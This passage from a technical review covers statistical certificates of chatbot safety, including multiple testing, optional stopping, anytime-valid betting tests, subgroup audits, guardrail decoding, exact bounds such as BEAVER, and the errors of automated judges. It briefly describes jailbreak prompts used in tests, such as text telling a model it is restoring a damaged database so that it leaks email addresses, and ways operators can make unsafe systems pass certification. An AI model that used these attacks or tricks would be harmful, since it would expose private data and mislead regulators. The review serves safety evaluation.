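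Learn then Test suits a certificate better than conformal risk control because it gives both a bound and an error probability for the setting that the operator will use. Conformal risk control gives no error probability.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the testing procedure, and the share of certified chatbots that meet the bound can be much lower. Suppose 1,000 operators each test 3,000 conversations and get a certificate if they find no failures. 900 of them have chatbots with a true failure rate just above the 0.1% bound, and the other 100 have chatbots with a rate of 0.01%. About 5% of the first group pass by chance, which is 45 operators, and about 74% of the second group pass, which is 74 operators. Of the 119 certificates, 45 are false, or 38%, even though each chatbot that exceeds the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing.

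To work out the probability that a certified chatbot is safe, a regulator would need to know what proportion of the chatbots tested were unsafe. A Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about that proportion and updates it with the test results, so a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong answer.

### Testing many categories

An operator can use a correct formula for each test and still issue a false certificate. Suppose a usage policy has 45 categories of forbidden content. The operator tests each one at 95% confidence and publishes a 0.1% bound for every category that passes. If the true failure rate were just above 0.1% in every category and the samples were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 90%.

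With a Bonferroni correction, the error probability for each category falls to 0.05/45, or about 0.11%. The chance of any false certificate is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Each category needs about 6,800 clean samples instead of 2,995. If each category needs its own prompts, such as prompts about weapons or self-harm, the total is about 306,000. If reviewers can check the same random conversations against all 45 categories, about 6,800 are enough in total.

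An operator can avoid the correction by issuing a single certificate, and only if every category passes. That certificate can be false only if a category with too high a failure rate passed its own test, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other categories there are. But if even one category fails, the operator gets no certificate.

Another option is to count a conversation as a failure if it violates any of the 45 categories. If 2,995 random conversations contain no violations, the total failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the rate for each category can't be higher than the total. This approach needs by far the fewest conversations, but it bounds each category's violations only as a share of all conversations, so it would provide little information about how the chatbot responds to people who ask about weapons.

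### Stopping or retesting until the system passes

A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a violation. If its operator can draw a fresh sample after each failed test and report only the one that passes, the operator has a better than even chance of getting a certificate within 14 attempts. The same problem arises if the operator changes the chatbot between attempts without making it safer.

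Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that an undisclosed policy let a few favored companies test several private versions of a model and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live leaderboard showed that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models.

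Developers can also overestimate a system's performance by trying many prompts or configurations on the same test items and reporting the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. In their experiments, the best score could be too optimistic, and correcting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default configuration. They propose freezing a shortlist after the search, then using one set of new test items to choose a candidate from it and another set to score that candidate.

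Optional stopping is harder to spot. Suppose the operator plans to test 2,995 conversations but finds one violation. It then looks up the sample size required when one violation is allowed, and continues to 4,742. Each sample size is correct for a test planned in advance, but having two chances to pass raises the error probability from 5% to 7.6%. A third chance, at about 6,300 conversations with two violations allowed, raises it to about 9%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value and never has to stop will eventually get a significant result even when there is nothing to find.

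The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and stopping rule in advance and disclose every attempt. An operator that may want to retest can divide its error probability among the attempts, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs 3,688 clean conversations and the second needs 4,380.

Anytime-valid tests let the operator check the results after every conversation and stop at any time. They work like a bet against the claim that the chatbot is unsafe. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the evidence as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence against the claim.

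For a tolerated rate of 0.1%, one such game starts with $1. Each clean conversation multiplies the bettor's money by 1.0005, and each violation cuts it roughly in half. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the bettor breaks even on average, and if it is higher, the bettor loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches $20 and claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%.

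With no violations, this takes 5,993 conversations, about twice the fixed requirement, and each violation adds about 1,400. The bettor could stake more and reach $20 after 2,998 clean conversations, but one violation would then add about 6,900. An operator that expects an occasional violation should bet cautiously. It can also change its stake, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the next result.

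Anytime-valid methods can save work overall if testers also choose their cases well. *CELEUS* (2026) picks the most informative items from a fixed pool, fills in the rest with predictions from a cheaper source, and corrects for the uneven selection. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than the comparison methods. It also identifies a gap in an earlier method, whose proof assumed fixed groups of test items even though the method formed the groups from the same data it used to calculate the interval.

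### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A bound on the average failure rate can be correct while the system fails often for some of its users. Suppose 1% of the operator's conversations are with people in crisis. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of these. If all 30 are clean, the exact formula gives a bound of 9.5% for this group. So the chatbot could fail in fewer than 0.1% of all conversations and still produce self-harm content in more than 9% of those with people in crisis.

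Zhou and colleagues examined a language-model system that extracts 28 types of social information, such as housing stability and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement on individual types ranged from 58% to 100%. A hospital that relied on the average might not notice that the system was getting one type wrong in about four cases out of ten.

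If testers know which groups matter, they can sample and certify each one separately, correcting for the number of groups where necessary, but this can take a lot of screening. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% for people in crisis, the operator needs 2,995 of their conversations, and finding that many in random traffic would require screening about 300,000.

If nobody knows which groups are at risk, testers have to search for them. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor use the results so far to choose which kind of case to check next, and they control the error probability with an anytime-valid test. On the clinical notes, their automated auditor learned to focus on the types of information that the system handled worst.

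Finding a bad subgroup this way is good evidence that one exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists. When the researchers simulated a system with a weakness in chemistry, audits that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it. They prove that passing an audit establishes the safety of every sufficiently large subgroup only if the auditor would eventually find any bad one. Their experiments counted only subgroups that made up at least 5% of cases, so an audit with the same settings would not be designed to catch a failure confined to the 1% of conversations with people in crisis.

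## What is bounded when the system generates text

Every bound so far has limited the number of failures per case. A case is one scan for a system that reads medical scans, but for a chatbot it could be a reply, a conversation or a year of use. A failure rate of 0.1% means something different for each.

### Replies, prompts, conversations and deployments

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe reply on one run and a harmful reply on another, so even a single prompt has a failure rate.

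| Unit | What a rate of 0.1% means | How testers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | One in 1,000 replies to this prompt is a violation | Send the same prompt many times |
| A distribution of prompts | One in 1,000 replies to randomly drawn prompts is a violation | Send many random prompts once each |
| A conversation | One in 1,000 conversations contains at least one violation | Review whole conversations drawn at random |
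| A deployment | There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of any violation in, say, a year of use | Calculate it from another rate, because each year is only one case |

A rate over a distribution of prompts can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose chatbot A produces a violation 0.1% of the time whatever the prompt, while chatbot B always produces one for a particular 0.1% of prompts and never for the rest. If testers send each random prompt once, both chatbots have a failure rate of 0.1%. But anyone who learns one of B's bad prompts can get a violation every time, while someone who sends A the same prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

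The rate per conversation can be much higher than the rate per reply. If a chatbot fails in 0.1% of its replies, and a conversation contains 50 replies that fail independently, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%

Replies in a real conversation aren't independent, because the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. If conversations are 50 replies long and 0.1% of replies are violations, the share of conversations containing a violation can range from 0.1%, when every reply in an affected conversation is a violation, to 5%, when no conversation contains more than one. A tester who knows nothing about the dependence can still multiply the rate per reply by 50 to get an upper limit on that share.

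This works only if the 0.1% is an average over all the replies, including late ones. Many tests cover only a chatbot's first reply to a single prompt. If the first ten replies each fail 0.1% of the time and the next 40 each fail 1% of the time, the chance of at least one violation in the conversation is about 34%, assuming the failures are independent.

Testing whole conversations is simpler and takes no more reading. To show that at most 0.1% of 50-reply conversations contain a violation, reviewers need 2,995 clean conversations, or 149,750 replies. If they tested single replies instead, they would need a bound of 0.002% per reply, which takes about 149,800 clean replies from separate conversations.

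Even a low violation rate per conversation adds up over a deployment. Someone who talks once a day to a chatbot that commits a violation in 0.1% of conversations has about a 31% chance of encountering one within a year, if the violations are independent.

### Bounds on an average score

Some certificates for generated text measure how closely answers match a reference text, rather than counting violations. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certified language models that look up relevant examples before they answer. Its typical loss was one minus a score for similarity to the reference. If the system wrote several answers to a question, the loss counted only the best one. A low certified risk therefore meant that, on average, at least one answer resembled the reference, however bad the others were.

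Their bound is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. With n calibration cases and an average loss of r, they find the value of u above r that satisfies

r ln(r/u) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − u)) = ln(1/e)/n

where e is again the error probability. They also calculate a second bound from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower. If r is zero, the equation becomes (1 − u)^n = e, which is the exact formula for a sample with no failures. With 500 cases, an average loss of 5% and 95% confidence, the method gives a bound of about 7.5%, compared with 10.5% from Hoeffding.

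On four datasets, the bounds stayed above the average losses observed in testing, sometimes by as little as 0.001. The paper also proves that looking up examples lowers the bound, but the proof covers a simplified one-layer model and assumes the lookup works better than chance.

C-SafeGen, the later method from Kang and colleagues, uses the same formula with a guardrail model's score as the loss. It also changes how the language model writes, checking the text claim by claim:

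1. The language model writes until a claim seems complete. The system infers this from a high probability that the next token is a period or line break.
2. The guardrail model scores everything written so far.
3. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the highest score for any unsafe category by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and has the model write another.
4. If the model gets stuck, the system disturbs its stored internal state, for example with random noise, to produce something different.

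The operator can adjust the margin. The paper's Theorem 1 bounds the risk for one setting, and Theorem 2 uses the same approach as Learn then Test to find settings that meet a target.

Kang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the risk of a single output is at most u with probability at least 1 − e. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that the *average* risk is at most u, with confidence 1 − e, because it relies on two inequalities that compare a sample average with the true average.

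Suppose 10% of a chatbot's outputs have a risk score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. With a very large calibration set, the certified bound will be just above 0.1. Read literally, the theorem would mean that at 95% confidence no more than 5% of outputs have a risk above this bound, but 10% do. The wording is probably shorthand, since the experiments compare the bound with average risk, and C-RAG words its own result the same way. But an operator who quoted the theorem to a regulator would overstate the guarantee.

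A bound on the average score also differs from a bound on the share of violations. If the average is at most 10%, the share of outputs scoring 0.5 or more could be anywhere from zero to 20%. An operator who needs to know how many outputs are violations can choose a cutoff in advance, count every output scoring above it as a failure, and use the exact formula from the chatbot example.

A third theorem states that, without the noise in step 4, claim-by-claim checking gives the same mix of outputs as writing complete replies and discarding the unsafe ones. This isn't true in general. Suppose a reply starts with claim A or claim B, each half the time, and both are safe. After A, 90% of possible second claims are unsafe, and after B none are. If the system discarded whole unsafe replies, 9% of the remaining ones would start with A. If it rewrites only the second claim, 50% will. This doesn't affect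 the risk bound, which is based on the outputs the system actually produced, but the system starts replies with claims that are likely to lead to unsafe ones more often than the theorem implies.

Kang and colleagues tested two Llama models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests, adding text optimized to get past the models' safety training. Claim-by-claim checking had the lowest certified and observed risk of the six methods they compared. With a target of 0.10, the observed average stayed below the target in every setting they evaluated, and stricter margins lowered the average further. Each reply took about seven seconds, or under five with a faster version, compared with over 40 for a method that writes ten replies and keeps the safest.

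A target of 0.10 is loose because it would permit one in ten replies to be an outright violation. The prompts were attacks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer violations, but these tests can't show how many fewer.

### A guardrail that both filters and measures

C-SafeGen uses the same guardrail model to filter out claims and to measure the risk of the text that remains. If the model can't detect some kind of harmful text, that text passes the filter and then receives a low risk score.

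Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail gives 80 of the harmful drafts a risk score near 1 and the other 20 a score near 0, the same as the harmless drafts. The system discards the 80 and sends the remaining 920 to users. The average risk score of those 920 replies is close to zero, but 20 of them, or 2.2%, are harmful. Testing more replies would make the certified bound more misleading, because it would fall toward zero while the true rate stayed at 2.2%.

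The overlap also weakens the comparison between methods, because a system that rewrites text until a guardrail approves it should do well when the same guardrail scores its output. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality and coverage, and that the classifier may be incomplete or biased.

An operator can reduce the problem by having people, or a model with different weaknesses, judge the outputs. Testers can also correct a bound for a judge's errors if they measure those errors on text that has passed the filter. In the example, the guardrail misses 20% of harmful drafts but 100% of the harmful replies that reach users.

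### How often a system must decline

A system can decline to answer instead of rewriting its answer. Kotte counts failures to find the minimum rate at which it must decline. Let p be the failure rate if the system answers every case, a the share of cases it answers, and t the tolerated failure rate among those answers.

The failures among the answered cases make up at most at of all cases. The declined cases make up 1 − a, and at worst every one of them would have been a failure. Together these must account for all the original failures:

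p ≤ at + (1 − a)

Rearranging gives the minimum share of cases to decline:

1 − a ≥ (p − t)/(1 − t)

With p = 24% and t = 10%, this is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, as in Kotte's example. Out of 1,000 cases, the system would get 240 wrong. If it declines 156 of those, it gets 84 wrong out of the remaining 844, which is just under 10%. If the target were 10% of all cases, with declined cases counted as safe, it would have to decline only 14%.

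To reach the minimum, the system must decline only cases that it would get wrong. If it declined at random, its error rate would stay at 24% however often it declined. Real confidence scores perform somewhere between these two extremes. For most of Kotte's tasks, the best score measured how closely several answers to the same question agreed. When the task was to extract names from news text, this score ranked a correct output above an incorrect one about 71% of the time.

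For a target of 10%, the minimum averaged 36% for multiple-choice questions, 40% for extracting names and 58% for open questions, so Kotte's low certification counts at strict targets are unsurprising. The best method certified 72 of the 88 combinations where the losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. At a target of 40%, it certified 28% of combinations for extracting names and 13% for open questions. The certificates were reliable on data from the same source, where one of the best method's 409 failed across five random splits, but most failed when Kotte applied them to a different dataset.

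The minimum is much lower when failures are rare. A chatbot that produces self-harm content in 2% of its replies could in principle reduce that to 0.1% by declining only 1.9% of the time. In practice it would also decline many harmless requests, because no filter picks out exactly the right replies. Declining can also be a failure. Under SB 243, an operator's protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so a chatbot that only refuses to answer them would not comply with the protocol.

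### Writing down the population of prompts

A bound over a distribution of prompts is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which prompts the testers could have drawn. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying that distribution. The tester describes possible situations as a graph, a network of linked items. The program repeatedly selects part of the graph at random, turns it into a prompt and sends it to the model. A separate judge labels each response, and the program calculates a confidence interval. An auditor can read the program to see what the certificate covers, and can rerun the program.

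The unit can be a whole conversation. In one program, a graph links harmful questions that have similar meanings, and each conversation follows a random path through it. The next question is further from the harmful goal if the model refuses to answer and closer if it complies. A single harmful reply makes the conversation a failure, so the bound accounts for any dependence between replies.

Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test models that answer questions about images, drawing 200 simulated driving scenes for each test. They asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain.

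In rain, the model's mistake was to say no when the road was clear, which would more likely delay a car than crash it, though the paper describes the result as a critical safety risk. A second model, Llava, made a more dangerous mistake when it answered that there was no need to stop in a scene with a barrier directly ahead. Each mistake counts as one failure, so the bound limits wrong answers without accounting for how dangerous they are.

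Whoever writes the program can also influence the result. In the braking test, the program randomly either places a barrier in the road or leaves the road clear. A model that always answered "stop" would be right exactly as often as the program placed a barrier.

### Exact bounds for one prompt

Sending the same prompt many times is a slow way to find rare violations. If testers can see the probability that the model gives each possible next token, they can calculate the probability of any reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound a prompt's failure rate without sampling.

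BEAVER explores a tree of possible replies, always extending the most likely unfinished one. When it completes a reply, a fixed rule labels it safe or a violation. In a small example from the paper, the prompt asks for a computer command that lists files, and the rule forbids dangerous commands. After eight calls to the model, BEAVER has found safe replies with a total probability of 58% and a file-deleting reply with a probability of 9%, leaving 33% unresolved. The probability of a safe reply is therefore between 58% and 91%. These bounds come from adding probabilities, so they need no confidence level.

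To extend the result to many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random for each of three tasks. They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of a violation was above 10%, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. In the privacy task, the prompts asked for people's email addresses, and a response was a violation if it contained any of 3,294 real addresses from Enron's emails. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky, at 95% confidence.

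The 42% is a share of prompts, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per reply. Since each risky prompt leads to a violation more than 10% of the time, at least 4.2% of replies across all the prompts would contain one of the addresses. The true figure is much higher, because the probability of a violation on an average prompt was about half. The prompts were also quite alike, since they combined 50 email requests with variations on a single jailbreak text, which told the model it was restoring a damaged database.

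The true share of risky prompts can be higher than the upper end of BEAVER's interval, because the method counts unresolved prompts as not risky. In a test of the smallest model for toxic language, it classed 54 of 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 unresolved. The interval for the risky share was 14% to 23%, but if all the unresolved prompts were risky, the upper end would be about 58%. A prompt classed as safe can still produce a violation up to 10% of the time.

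BEAVER also works only for short replies. The limit in these tests was 16 or 32 tokens, which is enough for an email address but not for a conversation about self-harm. BEAVER requires token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights, whereas Levy and Perl's certificate requires only the outputs.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER to test another set of email requests. They report that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts. This figure is an average over ten requests, each tested with 50 random jailbreak texts, and three requests account for all of it. For those three, the model leaked an address at least 79% of the time. That is the highest lower bound their formula can give with 50 samples, so the real rate was probably close to 100%. For most of the other seven, the model almost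 never leaked an address. The average was also 24% without any jailbreak text, so the attacks don't explain it.

When they sampled one reply per prompt instead, the interval for the share of safe replies was 94–99%. They attribute the difference to sampling with the model's default settings for choosing tokens, whereas BEAVER uses the raw probabilities. This may be part of the reason, but default settings usually make likely replies even likelier, so a model that nearly always leaks an address under the raw probabilities should also leak it often under the default settings. The two tests may have measured different things. A certificate should specify the settings it covers.

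Nazeri and colleagues calculate only a lower bound on the probability of harm, but they can find much rarer violations. They compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless replies, and use the difference to steer the search toward branches likely to be harmful. If the steering is poor, the bound will be low but still correct, because every violation they find adds its exact probability to the total.

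In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no violations and gave an interval for the probability of harm from zero to about 5%. With the same amount of generated text, the search method proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million at one setting. If a million people sent this exact prompt, there would be at least a 45% chance of at least one harmful reply. For another model and a similar prompt, the lower bound was never above about 3 in 100 trillion. That proves a harmful reply is possible, but the bound has little practical importance. The harm rule in these experiments only checked whether a reply contained one of three terms, so a harmless sentence could trigger it.

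### Proving a breach and supporting compliance

A lower bound on the failure rate remains valid even when the search is incomplete. If testers find violating replies whose probabilities add up to 9%, the failure rate is at least 9%, whatever the remaining replies contain. An upper bound has to allow for all the replies they haven't checked.

The same applies to prompts. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic resembles BEAVER's privacy prompts, and 42% of those prompts produce a leak more than 10% of the time. Then at least 0.042% of all replies contain a leak, even if no other prompt ever produces one. A low upper bound for the same prompts would provide no information about the other 99% of traffic.

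Lower bounds are also easier to check than upper bounds. BEAVER and the method from Nazeri and colleagues produce the harmful replies themselves, so a regulator can read them and discard any that the judge mislabeled. To check an upper bound, the regulator would have to look for missed violations among thousands of replies that the judge labeled safe.

Under a total ban, one confirmed violation proves a breach, while an upper bound on the violation rate can support a claim of compliance but not prove it. If a law instead sets a maximum rate, a lower bound above that rate would prove a breach, but an upper bound below it would prove compliance only if the sample represented all the use that the law covers.

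Most duties in current AI laws are of neither kind, so even an exact lower bound may not prove a breach. Under the EU's new ban on certain sexual images, for example, a prompt that produced such an image at least 10% of the time would be strong evidence that the output was "reproducible". The authority would still have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, and the provider could respond with an upper bound showing that such prompts rarely succeed.

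## Errors by the automated judges that count failures

People can review 3,000 conversations but not millions, so many testers use a language model as the judge. It is fast and cheap, but it misses some violations and flags some harmless replies. Testers can measure these errors and correct for them, but when failures are rare, the correction can take more human work than not using an automated judge.

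We assume for now that every conversation has one correct label and that careful reviewers find it, although experts sometimes disagree. Two numbers then describe the judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of violations the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of compliant conversations it flags.

### False alarms outnumber rare violations

Suppose the chatbot operator's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and 0.1% of conversations contain a violation. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judge flags 90 of the 100 that contain violations and 999 of the 99,900 compliant ones. That makes 1,089 flagged conversations, so the failure rate calculated from the raw count is about 11 times the true rate.

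In general, the share of conversations that the judge flags is

flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

where p is the true failure rate. When p is small, the FPR dominates. If the judge caught only half as many violations, the number of flags would barely change, from 1,089 to 1,044. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about systems that estimate how much content breaks a platform's rules. Its rule of thumb is to start correcting the raw figure when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, it is 92% of the measured rate.

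Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology:

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction is very sensitive to mistakes about the FPR. If the FPR is 1% but the operator believes it is 0.9%, the corrected failure rate will be 0.21%, twice the true value. If the operator believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate will be below zero.

An operator can also skip the correction. The judge flags at least TPR × p of all conversations, so p can't exceed the flag rate divided by the TPR. This limit holds for any FPR, but here it is 1.2%, which is too high to certify 0.1%.

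### A test that allows for the judge's errors

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step certification test that combines a few human labels with many labels from an automated judge.

1. Reviewers label a random sample of the system's outputs, and the judge labels the same outputs. The testers compare the two sets of labels to estimate the TPR and FPR.
2. They convert the tolerated rate, t, into the flag rate that the judge would produce if the system failed at exactly that rate: t' = FPR + (TPR − FPR)t.
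3. They subtract a margin from t' to allow for chance.
4. The judge labels a much larger random sample. The system passes if the share of flagged outputs is below t' minus the margin.

At 95% confidence, the margin is

1.645 × √( t'(1 − t')/m + t² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − t)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

where m is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, n₁ is the number of violations that the reviewers find, and n₀ is the number of outputs that they find compliant. The first term under the square root covers luck in the large sample. The other two cover uncertainty about the TPR and the FPR, so fewer human labels mean a wider margin and a harder test.

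According to the abstract, the method controls the error probability in finite samples, but Theorem 5.1 gives a weaker guarantee. It allows the error probability to exceed the chosen 5% by an amount that shrinks as m, n₁ and n₀ grow. A chatbot that rarely fails produces few violations, so n₁ may stay tiny. If reviewers find two violations and the judge flags both, the formula puts the TPR at 100% and adds no margin for error in that estimate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using exact methods such as Clopper–Pearson intervals then.

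### What it takes to certify 0.1%

With a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the operator's t' is 1% + 89% × 0.1%, or 1.089%. Even if the chatbot never commits a violation, the judge flags 1% of its conversations, so the test has to distinguish a flag rate of 1% from one of 1.089%.

To shrink the margin to that difference of 0.089 percentage points, the operator needs about 34,000 conversations that reviewers have labeled compliant. This assumes that the judge labels enough other conversations for their sampling error to add almost nothing to the margin. Even then, the chatbot has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the estimated FPR is about as likely to be too low as too high. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 77,000 such conversations.

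Without the judge, 2,995 human labels that show no failures are enough to certify the same 0.1% limit on the failure rate, and a chatbot that never fails is sure to pass. An operator that had collected 34,000 such labels could ignore the judge and certify a limit of 0.009%.

The gap widens as the tolerated rate falls. Cutting that rate to a tenth requires ten times as many labels without the judge and 100 times as many with it.

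| Tolerated rate (t) | Flag rate at that limit (t') | Human labels needed with the judge, for a 50% chance of passing | Human labels needed without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.89% | About 330 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.089% | About 34,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0089% | About 3.4 million | 29,956 |

The calculation also assumes that the TPR is known. If a chatbot never fails, reviewers have no violations from which to estimate the TPR. The operator would have to take violations from another system, or write them, and assume that the judge would detect the chatbot's own violations at the same rate.

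Human reviewers make mistakes too. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people miss more cases when what they are looking for is rare. If reviewers all see the same low rate, their errors can become correlated, so a majority vote may not fix the problem. If they missed half of all violations, 3,000 clean labels would support an upper bound on the violation rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The operator could check for missed violations by mixing some known ones into the conversations.

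### Experiments and the cost of not knowing the judge

Feng and colleagues simulated 1,000 certifications for each setting, with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. When the judge had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, their test rejected safe systems much less often than a test that used only the 100 human labels. This advantage disappeared when the false positive rate reached 50%, but the test still certified unsafe systems no more than 5% of the time.

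They found a similar pattern with real models. They certified small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, as well as the replies of Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot model, using judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tolerated failure rates ranged from 1% to 99%, so these experiments don't cover limits as strict as 0.1%.

Estimates from a small calibration set can vary widely. In worked examples from the hate speech data, four samples of 25 posts, with the same classifier and judge, gave estimates of 0%, 8%, 16% and 53% for the judge's false positive rate. One example tolerated a classifier error rate of 30%. Under the 53% estimate, the judge would be expected to flag 67% of posts if the classifier were wrong 30% of the time. The judge flagged only 45%, so the test certified the classifier even though it was wrong 41% of the time. Feng and colleagues chose these samples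 to show how the methods can disagree, so such large errors may be unusual.

They also compared their test with an ideal version, which they call the oracle, that knows the TPR and FPR exactly. The oracle outperformed every practical method. In the chatbot example, it would have the same 50% chance of passing with about 37,000 judge labels and no human labels. The practical version therefore uses its 34,000 human labels almost entirely to measure how often the judge raises false alarms.

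Testers can narrow this gap by assuming that the judge's error rates lie within a certain range. In simulations, this reduced the number of safe systems that failed the test, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true rates are outside the range, the test may certify unsafe systems too often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set the range, then estimates the failure rate, TPR and FPR together. The best version of this method had up to about 30% lower mean squared error in estimating the failure rate than the strongest alternative. However, the method accepts some bias to achieve this, and a lower average error does not establish an upper bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level.

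### When an automated judge saves work

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely to pass a safe system than human labels alone. If the judge can label unlimited outputs and the human-labeled sample is large, the judge helps when

(TPR − FPR)² > [ t² TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − t)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

The right side grows very quickly as p approaches zero, so safer systems need better judges. For a chatbot that fails at half the tolerated rate, the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% helps only if the tolerated rate is above about 4.5%. If the tolerated rate were 0.1%, a judge with the same TPR would need an FPR below about 0.02% to help, which is fewer than one false alarm per 4,000 compliant conversations.

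An automated judge is useful for common failures, such as factual mistakes or unhelpful answers. It can also help with rare failures if people check everything it flags, because this removes the false alarms.

Suppose reviewers confirm 100 violations and the judge flags 90 of them. At 97.5% confidence, its true positive rate is at least 82%. The operator then runs the judge on 4,500 random conversations, and reviewers check the roughly 45 that it flags. If none is a violation, the operator can certify a violation rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. Reviewers will have labeled about 145 conversations, instead of the 2,995 they would need to label without the judge.

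The 100 known violations are the weak point, because they must be about as easy for the judge to spot as the chatbot's own. They won't be if the same judge already filters the chatbot's replies, as the guardrail model does in C-SafeGen.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge without estimating its TPR or FPR. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it:

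estimate = human failure rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on the large sample − judge's flag rate on the human-labeled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the large sample but only 10% of the human-labeled one. The human-labeled sample probably contains a smaller share of violations than the large one, so the method raises the estimate. The judge's false alarms inflate both flag rates equally on average, so they cancel out. The original method sets λ, the weight on this adjustment, to 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that minimizes the estimate's variance.

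The more strongly the judge's labels correlate with human labels, the fewer human labels are needed for a given precision. If 10% of conversations contain violations, the operator's judge can reduce the number needed by about 80%. If only 0.1% do, the same judge reduces it by about 7%, because more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms.

If a chatbot never fails, the original method would need about 27,000 human labels to have a 50% chance of certifying a failure rate below 0.1%. PPI++ would set λ to zero, because there would be no violations for the judge's labels to predict, and would give the same meaningless 0% to 0% interval as the central limit theorem. The operator would then have to use the exact formula, which requires 2,995 human labels with no violations.

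In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference usually passed more safe systems than their own test did, though it never beat the oracle. They defend their test by pointing out that it reports the judge's error rates, which help testers choose a judge and decide how many labels to collect.

A judge's error rates can vary with the system it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. On math questions the scores were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

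Reusing one model's calibration for another can therefore be worse than making no correction. In Fiedler's biology example, a corrected comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. PPI++ performed well in the simulations because it used separate human labels for each model. An operator that replaces the model behind its chatbot would need new human labels, even if it kept the same judge.

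### Certificates for the judge itself

Another approach is to certify the judge before using it. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculate an upper bound on how often a fine-tuned guardrail model mislabels the outputs of a particular system. Testers would normally calculate such a bound from labeled examples kept out of training, because a model can memorize the examples it was trained on. Lamb and colleagues instead use the training examples and raise the bound according to how much the model could have memorized.

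How much a judge could have memorized of its training labels is measured by the length of the compressed file that stores the changes made in fine-tuning. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, these changes were reduced to as little as 80 bits, far too little to memorize thousands of labels. Ordinary fine-tuning produced files of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, which has about 300,000 examples. The resulting upper bound on the error rate was 100%, which is true of any judge.

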